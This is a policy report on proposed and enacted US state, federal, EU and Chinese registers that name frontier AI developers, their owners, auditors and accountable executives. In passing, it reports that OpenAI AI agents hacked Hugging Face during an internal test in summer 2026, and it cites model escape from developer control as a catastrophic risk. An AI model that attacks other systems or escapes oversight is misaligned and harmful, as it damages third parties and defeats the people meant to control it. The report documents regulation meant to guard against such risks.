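# Public registers of safety auditors, insurers and accountable executives for frontier AI developers

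## What a register is and what frontier developers already disclose

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, that trains the largest general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring these companies to disclose how they guard against very large accidents, and members of Congress have proposed several national bills. A public register of safety auditors, insurers and accountable executives would also name the outside firm that checks a developer's safety work, the insurer that would pay for harm, and the senior person who answers for the company's decisions. As of December 2026, no US law has created such a register, but parts of it appear in state laws, federal bills and a voluntary agreement with the White House.

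### Who counts as a frontier developer

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The count includes the original training run and any later training that modifies the model, according to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. A company that has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines both terms the same way.

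These laws deal with "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harms such as a chatbot giving thousands of customers bad refund advice.

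Outsiders have trouble telling even which companies California's SB 53 covers, because developers hold the records of their own training runs. Legislators seem to have seen the problem, since the Act directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year and to consider whether parties other than the developer could verify who falls under them. But the Act does not create a list of covered companies.

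### Why outsiders want the names

A taxi passenger cannot inspect the cab's brakes before getting in, and a pedestrian has no dealings with the taxi firm until one of its cabs hits them. Both would like to know which garage last inspected the cab, which insurer would pay for an injury and up to what amount, and who at the firm can order a faulty cab off the road.

Like pedestrians near cars, people outside a frontier developer can be harmed by machines that others run, but they have more at stake and can see less. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step human direction) from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. Members of both political parties proposed bills afterward, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

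An auditor's name would let outsiders check whether it has a financial stake in the developer and how well its earlier verdicts held up. An executive's name would give regulators and courts a person to question. An insurer's name is less obviously useful, and matters to a possible victim mainly alongside the limit of cover, the most the insurer will pay under the policy, because the two together give some idea of whether a large claim would be paid.

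Some advocates also hope that an insurer with its own money at risk will push the developer to be careful. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt it. Their evidence comes from cyber insurance, where insurers judged clients by long questionnaires and set most premiums by revenue or industry sector, so clients who spent more on security often paid no less. Their argument doesn't affect the victim's interest in getting paid, but it does mean that an insurer's name on a record is poor evidence that anyone has inspected the developer's safety practices.

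### What makes a list a register

A register is a list kept by a public authority, with required entries, a duty to update them and a penalty for false or missing ones. For example, a town hall might keep a register of cabs that gives each cab's owner, garage, insurer and responsible manager. A firm that changes insurer must send in a correction, and the town hall fines any firm that leaves an entry blank or gives false information.

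A disclosure on a developer's website is only the company's own statement, like a sign in a cab that reads "fully inspected and insured." This is true even where a law requires the disclosure and punishes lies in it. The company chooses the wording and layout, and such pages don't let readers look up every developer in one place.

A crash report that a firm sends to the town hall, where the clerk locks it in a drawer, is a confidential filing. The authority learns something from it, but future passengers don't.

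When the manager signs a paper stating that the brakes work, the signed paper is a certification. It records that a particular person made the claim on a particular day, which can matter a great deal if the claim turns out to be false. A register need not include certifications, and a certification can stay unread in a private file for years.

A licence is permission to carry passengers at all, and the town hall can refuse it or take it away. A register entry is neither permission nor a judgment of the firm, so a firm with dreadful brakes could have a flawless entry. Real laws can mix the two. From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file, under the section of state law in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). Like a licence, the filing is a condition of operating,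 but the section gives the state office no power to turn a developer away for being unsafe.

Several federal proposals would have the Commerce Department license or register auditors. Such a list would help a developer choose a competent auditor, but the public could not use it to find out which auditor had inspected which developer.

Any disclosure regime, whether it covers taxis, banks or AI models, can be assessed by asking what the record contains, who may read it, who checks it, and what happens if an entry is false or missing. A weak answer to one of these questions can undermine good answers to the others. For example, if a town hall publishes a complete list of taxi inspections but never checks with the garage that they took place, the list will still contain whatever the taxi firm chose to write down.

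### What California requires

California's legislature first passed a much heavier bill, SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener. It focused on developers' liability for harm and would have made developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, records that the bill also required the ability to shut a model down completely and placed duties on auditors and companies that supply computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, then convened an expert working group to design a policy for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Wiener returned with SB 53, which he described as "more focused on transparency", and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

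The disclosures SB 53 requires are mostly documents. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework covers ten topics, including the capability thresholds that would signal danger, the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using a model inside the company before release. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

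Every frontier developer, large or not, must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. Most of the required content is product information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results.

Besides these public documents, developers make two kinds of confidential filing to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Frontier developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours for the ordinary report, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers also submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

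California requires the developer to publish the framework and the transparency report on its own website, but the developer can redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow. The incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised, aggregated summary of incidents each year.

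No outside party has to confirm that a framework is adequate or that the developer follows it. The main substitute is reporting by the developer's own staff. The Act protects employees who work on safety risks when they report a danger or a violation to the Attorney General or federal authorities. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, but the Act does not require any particular one of them to act on the reports.

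A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a false or missing document or for breaking its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A false statement does not break the rule if it was reasonable and made in good faith. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so smaller ones must still publish and report but face no fine under this clause if they don't.

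Schwarcz and Wolff treat $1 million as a ceiling on penalties for major incidents, which is fair as far as SB 53's own penalties go. That is a thousandth of the property damage threshold for a catastrophic risk. Anyone harmed could still sue under other law, because SB 53 expressly leaves existing rights and remedies in place, but nothing in the Act would help them find out whether the developer could pay.

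SB 53 requires developers to disclose almost no names. The transparency report must give the developer's website and a way to contact the company, which need not be a named person. The framework must describe how the developer approaches the use of third parties to assess risk, and the report must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer could meet the second requirement by writing that an outside firm had run some of the tests, without identifying the firm, or that none had. The Act does not require developers to name an owner, an insurer or a responsible officer. Legislators added a duty to hire a third-party evaluator to the bill in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, which CSIS attributes to a lack of clear agreement on the issue.

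### Where the names are now

Auditors are more likely to be named publicly than insurers or accountable executives. Illinois became the first state to require outside audits when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (date from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The engrossed text of the bill requires the published audit report to list the people who took part and carry the lead auditor's signature. The audit covers whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework. The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, a year after the state's disclosure statement requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

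In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would require large developers to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the government. These organisations would also judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, a wider task than the Illinois audit. The draft omits the ownership filings that New York and Illinois require (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). On 23 July 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill based on that draft (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). By early December, Trahan had revised the bill and two rival measures had appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Anthropic has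 also circulated its own draft bill (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

The White House has relied on an agreement with developers. On 3 December 2026 it met six companies, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and announced that each would hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety. The companies will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that the accord is nonbinding, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law.

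| Instrument | Status, December 2026 | Whom the developer must name or hire |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed 2024 | Hire an outside auditor; a senior officer signs a yearly compliance statement |
| California SB 53 | Law | Nobody |
| New York disclosure statement | Law, from 1 January 2027 | Name owners and three points of contact |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; filings from 2027, audits from 2028 | Name owners and points of contact; hire an outside auditor, whose report names its staff |
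| FRONTIER Act | House bill, revised | Hire an independent verification organisation |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Hire an independent verification organisation; obtain approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Admit government evaluators, who test the models themselves |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft | Undergo review by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
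| White House accord | Nonbinding | Hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 |

No row contains an insurer. The three state laws do not require developers to disclose one, and neither the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison nor the summary by Hashim and colleagues mentions such a duty in the federal bills. The points of contact in New York and Illinois receive inquiries from the government but carry no responsibility for how the company behaves, so they are not accountable executives.

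## Registers of developers and their owners, and who may read them

The closest thing in US law to a public register of frontier developers is a list that New York must publish once section 1428 of its General Business Law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The section is part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which otherwise resembles California's SB 53. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's client note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025, negotiated changes with legislators, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks and insurers, will receive the filings and keep the list.

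### What New York asks for

A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model even partly in New York. The statement gives the company's name, any other names it trades under, and the addresses of its headquarters and its New York offices. It must also contain "all the information required by the office", according to the New York State Senate's text. This phrase may be the most useful part of the section, because it seems to let the office ask for an auditor's or insurer's name without a new law. A developer could object that the legislature meant only the items it listed.

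A private developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, meaning the people or firms that ultimately own the stake, whoever holds it on paper. It must also list anyone who held 5% or more in the previous five years. A developer whose shares trade on a stock exchange must list only current holders of 50% or more.

Suppose a private developer has one investor with a 7% stake and another with 4%, and a third sold a 6% stake three years ago. Its statement names the 7% holder and the former 6% holder. The company then lists its shares on a stock exchange, and a large fund builds up a 20% stake. The new statement names nobody, because nobody owns half the company.

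Anthropic will file under the lighter rule because it went public on 19 November 2026, six weeks before the section takes effect. If it had stayed private, it would have had to list Google and the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which both held stakes within the five-year period. Court filings in 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, and FTX held about 8% until its administrators sold the stake in 2024. The Associated Press reported that the first day's trading valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion, so an investor could own a stake worth $800 billion without appearing on the company's New York statement.

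Federal securities law already requires investors who pass 5% of a listed company's voting shares to report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes the reports. Anthropic's large shareholders can be found there. By treating listed companies differently, the New York rule avoids having the same facts filed twice, but readers of the state's list will have to know that the SEC's database exists, and the five-year history is lost.

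The percentages also fit some developers badly. Mark Zuckerberg controls roughly 60% of the votes at Meta with less than 15% of its shares. Section 1428 does not define "interest", so whether he owns a "fifty percent or greater interest" depends on whether the term means votes or shares. Google is a wholly owned subsidiary of a listed company, Alphabet, so it seems to meet the conditions for both the 5% rule and the 50% rule. Anthropic announced in 2023 that its Long-Term Benefit Trust would hold a special class of stock with the power to elect a growing share of its board, eventually a majority. Such a trust can greatly influence a company's attitude to risk while owning almost none of it. The office can write regulations under the Act and will probably need one on this point.

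The developer also names a first, second and third point of contact. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of a frontier model changes hands or any reported fact changes materially. If a developer operates without a current statement or leaves false information uncorrected, the office can fine it $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. That is a little over a minute's revenue for the smallest company the rule covers, which has annual revenue of $500 million. Wiley Rein reads the Act as also letting the state's Attorney General seek up to $1 million for a first failure to file and up to $3 million for later ones. Developers pay for the scheme in shares that the department sets.

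### What New York publishes

The office must "maintain and publish a list of large frontier developers who have filed disclosure statements", without the contact details. It is not clear whether the public will see the owners. The section may require only a list of company names, but such a list would have no contact details to remove, so the exclusion suggests that legislators expected the office to publish more of each statement.

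A freedom of information request may be another way to identify the owners. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* exempts two kinds of filing from the state's freedom of information law: reports of critical safety incidents and assessments of the risk from models that developers use internally. It does not exempt disclosure statements, so a journalist could request one, and the office would have to release it or refuse on a general ground such as personal privacy or trade secrets.

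Even a bare list of names would improve on the situation in California, where the public has no official way to learn which companies the law covers. But such a list contains only the companies that filed, so a reader cannot tell whether a missing company falls below the thresholds or has broken the law.

### The federal version

The registration clause of the FRONTIER Act, as Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July 2026, copies most of section 1428, including the ownership thresholds and the three contacts. The table lists the differences, based on the bill's text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

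| | New York, section 1428 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, from 1 January 2027 | House bill |
| Who files | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending, both over 36 months |
| Offices listed | Headquarters and New York offices | Headquarters and all US offices |
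| Renewal | Every two years, or on a material change | Every year, or on a material change |
| Daily penalty | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Who enforces the penalty | The state office, after a hearing | The US Attorney General, or a state one who has opted in, through a lawsuit |
| Power to ask for more items | Yes | Not in the clause |

The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction to make a developer comply. That probably matters more than the larger fine, since a company that ignored an injunction would be defying a judge. The bill lets the official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, set the form of the statement but gives no open-ended power over its contents, so adding an insurer to it would probably take an act of Congress.

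The publication clause appears to contain a drafting error. It directs the Under Secretary to publish a list of filers "excluding the contact information described in paragraph (k)(2)", but that paragraph covers the whole statement, including the owners. Someone could argue from this that owners should be kept off the public list, although the words "contact information" suggest that only the three contacts are excluded.

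It is not yet publicly known whether the clause has survived the bill's revision. Trahan released a section-by-section summary of the new version on 19 November, but the full text was still not out ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version widens incident reporting and adds disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Comparing the revised bill with its rivals on 4 December, Hashim and colleagues describe a regulator that could block dangerous models. None of these accounts mentions registration. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The original is still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's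 *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January must be reintroduced.

The revision also affects New York. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers over catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A company could have argued that an ownership filing was such an obligation. Under the November summary, the federal law would override state laws that protect the public less than it does and leave more protective ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). If the federal clause is still in the bill, lawyers could argue over whether New York's section 1428, which has a smaller fine but a wider power to ask questions, is the weaker of the two.

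### Which developers the lists would miss

Both versions start from California's threshold of 10^26 training operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year were trained with less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

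Anthropic will very likely still have to file, because the test applies to the company and one model above the threshold is enough. If "most" of its models fall below the threshold, some are still above it. The definition covers any company that "has trained" such a model, so a developer remains covered even if it later builds only smaller ones. But other duties in these laws apply to each model separately. A developer that releases a model below the threshold need not publish a transparency report for it, however capable the model is.

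The bigger gap is that a company could reach the frontier without crossing 10^26 operations. It would have no obligations to New York and would not appear on the list. More companies will be able to do this as training methods improve. Congress seems to have partly recognized the problem. The July bill tells the Under Secretary to review the thresholds every two years, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", but only allows the Under Secretary to raise them. Greater efficiency is a reason to lower them, because the same dangerous capability then takes fewer operations.

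The financial tests in New York and Washington leave out different companies. A developer with $600 million in yearly revenue that has spent $400 million on AI over three years would file only in New York, while one with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would file only in Washington. A laboratory with several billion dollars from investors but no revenue would file in neither place, since both tests require revenue. Anthropic's policy framework, which Baker Botts describes, avoids this gap by letting spending count on its own. It would cover a developer of very large models if its AI revenue passed $500 million a year or its AI research budget passed $1 billion.

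The registration duty covers models that a company keeps in-house, at least in principle, because it applies to developing and operating a model as well as to releasing one. In New York, though, some of that activity has to take place in the state. A company that trained a model in Texas and let only its California staff use it would not have to file in New York for that model, but it would have to file if it also sold New Yorkers access to another frontier model. The federal bill has no such geographical limit.

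However, neither statement has to list the developer's models. A company with one public chatbot would file the same information as a company that also had a much stronger internal system. The state would learn of the stronger system only through the confidential summaries of internal-use risk that large developers submit, as they do in California.

This gap matters because the summer 2026 attack on Hugging Face began inside an OpenAI test, with a model the company had not released, as Broadband Breakfast notes, citing Roll Call. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, covers only systems that an operator offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. It also sets its threshold by cost, at $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, instead of by number of operations. A cost threshold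 has the same problem with efficiency, since models fall below it as training gets cheaper.

### The European and Chinese lists

The European Union's AI Act provides for a list of models instead of companies. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold that it considers risky.

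The Commission must publish the list and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential business information. The Act does not specify what an entry should contain or require it to name the provider's owners. Models that a provider uses only internally are mostly outside the Act, provided the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights.

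Providers based outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative there before they put a general-purpose model on the market, unless the model is open-source and poses no systemic risk. The representative keeps the model's technical documentation for ten years and gives it to the EU's AI Office on request. If the representative believes the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. New York's points of contact have no comparable duty, and a developer could give the job to a junior employee. But the European list covers models, and the Act does not require it to name the representative.

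China has kept a register of algorithms since 2022. Its rules cover recommendation systems and similar services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, whatever their size. Providers must file within ten working days of launch, report changes within ten working days, and display their filing number on their website or app. Regulators can cancel the filing of a provider that gave false information and, in serious cases, fine it up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000).

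The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes each algorithm's name and type, the company, the product that uses it, the filing number, and a short description of how the algorithm works. Companies also submit a self-assessment of the algorithm's security and name an individual responsible for it, but neither appears in the published lists. Since 2023 the regulator has run a separate filing scheme for generative AI services open to the public. Its published list gives the model, the company, the province and the date, and had 302 entries by the end of 2024.

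China's register therefore records the name of a responsible person, which New York's does not, but only the government can see that name. This may be enough for an official who needs to call somebody after an accident, but it doesn't help a victim or a journalist.

### What happened when the public could look up owners

Governments have argued for a decade over public access to owners' names, mostly because criminals hide money behind companies. Britain went furthest, and since 2016 has required most UK companies to report their "people with significant control". These are people who hold more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove a majority of the board, or otherwise exercise significant influence. A similar test would cover a body such as Anthropic's trust once it could choose most of the directors. Like New York, Britain requires less disclosure from companies listed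 on major exchanges, because stock market rules already make their large shareholders public.

Anyone can search the British register online for free. Companies House, the official registrar, shows each person's name, nationality, country of residence, month and year of birth, and correspondence address. It withholds the day of birth and home address, and people who face a serious risk of violence can apply to have more details withheld.

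The register was still inaccurate after it opened to the public. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found about 4,000 owners listed as under two years old. Some were surely typing errors, but Companies House could do little about them because, until March 2024, it had to accept almost any properly completed form. Kevin Brewer, a businessman, had shown this weakness by registering a company with the business secretary, Vince Cable, as a director. In 2018 Brewer became the first person successfully prosecuted for filing false company information, and had to pay about £12,000.

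The law changed after eight years of open data and considerable embarrassment. Companies House can now question and reject filings, and since November 2025 it has been phasing in identity checks for directors and owners.

There is less evidence on how much people use ownership data. A government-commissioned study in 2019 estimated that Companies House data was worth between £1 billion and £3 billion a year to its users, but that figure covered data on accounts and directors as well as owners. A clearer example is OpenLux, a 2021 investigation in which Le Monde and other newspapers copied Luxembourg's public register and used it to trace the owners of thousands of companies. They could not have done this by requesting records one company at a time.

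On 22 November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a 2018 directive's requirement that member states open their registers of company owners to the general public. Two parties in Luxembourg had objected, one of whom feared kidnapping and blackmail. The court found that public access seriously interfered with private life and the protection of personal data. It accepted that fighting money laundering was a good reason to collect the names, but held that showing them to everyone went beyond what was strictly necessary. The judges observed that once the data is open, anyone can copy it and pass it on, and the people concerned can hardly defend themselves against abuse.

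The court still recognised that journalists and civil society groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in the names, and a 2024 directive gave them a right of access. But they can no longer look without first establishing who they are. Some countries, including Luxembourg, took their registers offline within days of the ruling.

The United States never opened its register of company owners to the public. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, made most small companies report their owners to the Treasury's financial crimes unit, for use by law enforcement and, in some cases, banks. Reporting began in January 2024, after lawsuits against the law had already started. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all domestic companies, so only foreign companies registered to do business in the US had to report. It expected about 12,000 of them to do so.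 Even without that change, the register would have contained little about frontier developers, because the law already exempted listed companies and companies with a US office, more than 20 full-time US employees and more than $5 million in US sales.

In 2023 New York's legislature passed a bill to create a public database of the owners of limited liability companies, then agreed with the governor to make the database confidential.

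The privacy objection is weaker for frontier developers than for a family firm in Luxembourg. Few investors own 5% of a private company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and most of those are funds or other companies, which have no personal details to protect. Where the owner is a person, New York could copy Britain and publish the name and the size of the stake without an address. Keeping the three contacts private is easier to defend, because they are employees who answer the state's letters, and publishing their details would help anyone planning to harass or impersonate them.

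Global Witness found the infant owners in the British register because the data was open, and the officials who held the same data had not acted on it. That is a good reason to let outsiders see a register of five million companies. New York's register will have perhaps a dozen entries, few enough for one official to compare every statement with share records in a week. Section 1428 lets the office fine a developer for a false entry but does not require it to look for one. If the office publishes only the companies' names, outsiders will not be able to check the entries.

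## Naming the safety auditor

New York's list will not name the people who check a developer's safety work, because section 1428 does not itself require it. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, and several bills would go further. An auditor's name is of little use unless readers know what the auditor did, because legislators and companies use "audit" for three different jobs.

### Three jobs called an audit

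A mechanic can test the brakes on one taxi. A clerk can check the service records to see whether the firm inspects every cab twice a year, as it promised. An engineer can judge whether twice a year is often enough. A firm could keep its promise and still run dangerous cabs if two inspections a year were too few.

To test an AI model, an outside group gets access to one version and tries, for example, to make it help with a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The result applies only to that version and those tasks. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) explains that even this limited testing is difficult, because researchers still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to measure.

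A compliance audit checks whether a developer did what it promised in its frontier AI framework. If the developer promised that a safety committee would approve every release, the auditor looks for the committee's minutes. In an adequacy assessment, the auditor judges whether the framework would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low if everyone followed it. This is harder because experts disagree about how large the risks are and how much any safeguard reduces them.

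Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should both verify a company's claims and judge its practices against outside standards. They also want auditors to look at the whole company as well as its released products, because a model can cause harm while the developer is still using it in-house.

They also propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company. They put the best current practice at level 1, recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet technically feasible. A register entry that read "audited by Firm X" would therefore leave out which job Firm X did and how much it had to rely on the developer's word.

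### Illinois and New York

Each year, the Illinois auditor must check whether the developer has followed the law's requirements for frontier AI frameworks, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The auditor should notice if the framework omits cybersecurity, which the law requires it to cover, or if staff ignored the framework. The law does not ask the auditor to decide whether a complete and faithfully followed framework is strong enough, although the law firm Cooley expects these audits to involve judging whether safeguards work.

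Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Privacy is not a permitted reason, so a developer would need another one to redact the audit staff's names. DLA Piper points out that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the full report. The Attorney General gets the same redacted copy as everyone else. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

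Illinois keeps no approved list of auditors. A developer may choose anyone who has the expertise and meets the law's independence rules.

S10373, a New York State Senate (2026) bill that Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May, would set up such a list. It would also require a yearly report from a "third party verifier". An identical bill reached the New York State Assembly (2026) in July, and neither has become law. Until 2029 a developer could hire any verifier, as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. After that it could use only verifiers that the state office had accredited for their expertise and their handling of conflicts of interest.

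The verifier would check compliance with the framework and point out where the framework is too vague to check. It would also decide whether the developer's redactions were lawful and whether its statements to the public and to officials were consistent with the findings. If a chief executive told reporters that the company tests every model for bioweapons risk, and the verifier found that it had skipped one, the verifier would have to report the mismatch. Illinois's list of audit contents, as DLA Piper and Cooley describe it, includes no such task.

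Under the New York bill, the verifier would publish the summary within 60 days of finishing the report, and the developer would have to link to it. The public would therefore almost certainly learn the verifier's name, and the developer could not soften the wording. However, the bill doesn't require naming the individuals who did the work, and it exempts the full report from the state's freedom of information law. The state office and the Attorney General could inspect an unredacted copy on request.

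### California's registry of auditors

California's AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates a public registry of AI auditors. The bill, as published in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires each auditor to give its business name and contact details, the California laws under which it conducts audits, its certifications, a description of its services in up to 500 words, and its standard operating procedure. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish these entries with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules.

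From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit needed to comply with California law must register first. The registry should open in 2027 because Governor Newsom ordered the agency to speed up, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

A reader of the registry could learn that a firm audits AI companies but not which ones, because auditors do not have to list their clients. California also doesn't require frontier developers to have an audit. A companion law, SB 813, lets auditors apply for a higher status as independent verification organisations (IVOs). It encourages developers to hire them by making an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI model. Courts will have to decide how much protection that gives developers.

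Other states are at an earlier stage. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for IVOs, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article by one of the people who developed the IVO idea, mentions a pilot in Connecticut.

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

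The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require every large frontier developer to have an annual compliance audit by an outside auditor. Very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a separate outside body, an IVO, to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. Roughly five companies are in that group, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

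The text from the U.S. House of Representatives does not require the compliance auditor to hold a licence. The auditor must have relevant experience, and the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The report must list the staff who worked on it, explain their conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them, and be signed by the lead auditor to certify the results. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. As in Illinois, the developer cannot remove names on privacy grounds, though it could try to argue that naming people who know its security arrangements endangers public safety.

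The required contents of the report do not include the auditing firm's name. A report would almost certainly show it anyway, but a register would need it as a required entry, along with the firm's registration number or address, because many people share a name.

The IVO's work is more demanding. It must hold a licence from the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and report at least every six months on whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as mitigation good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO's lead partner would therefore certify the accuracy of a report on whether benefits such as faster drug discovery and cheaper software justify some chance of a disaster that kills thousands. There is no accepted method for that calculation, and two honest IVOs could reach very different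 conclusions. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill partly because it lets methods change instead of fixing detailed technical standards in law.

Suppose an IVO finds a weakness and sends its report on 1 March. The report goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot hide it. By 15 March the developer must tell the IVO how it will address the weakness. Within another week the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough. By 31 March the developer must publish a redacted copy of the original report and send the Under Secretary a second document, which includes the IVO's opinion and the name, address, email and telephone number of both the IVO and its lead partner.

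The public might not see the lead partner's name, because the published copy of an IVO report may omit "personally identifiable information". The bill exempts what the Under Secretary receives from federal freedom of information requests. It also does not require publication of the IVO's opinion on the developer's fixes, so a reader might learn about a weakness but not whether the IVO thought the fix would work. If the Attorney General thinks a redaction goes too far, the Under Secretary must review it, but a journalist or a victim has no right to request a review.

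| | What the outsider checks | Who may do it | Names the public would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Compliance with the framework rules | Any qualified, independent auditor | Audit staff and lead auditor |
| New York S10373 (bill) | Compliance, redactions and public statements | Accredited verifiers from 2029 | The verifier |
| California AB 1405 (law) | No audit required | Registered auditors from 2029 | Auditors, without their clients |
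| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Compliance with the framework | Any qualified, independent auditor | Audit staff and lead auditor |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Adequacy of the safeguards | Licensed IVOs | Probably the IVO; the lead partner's name can be redacted |

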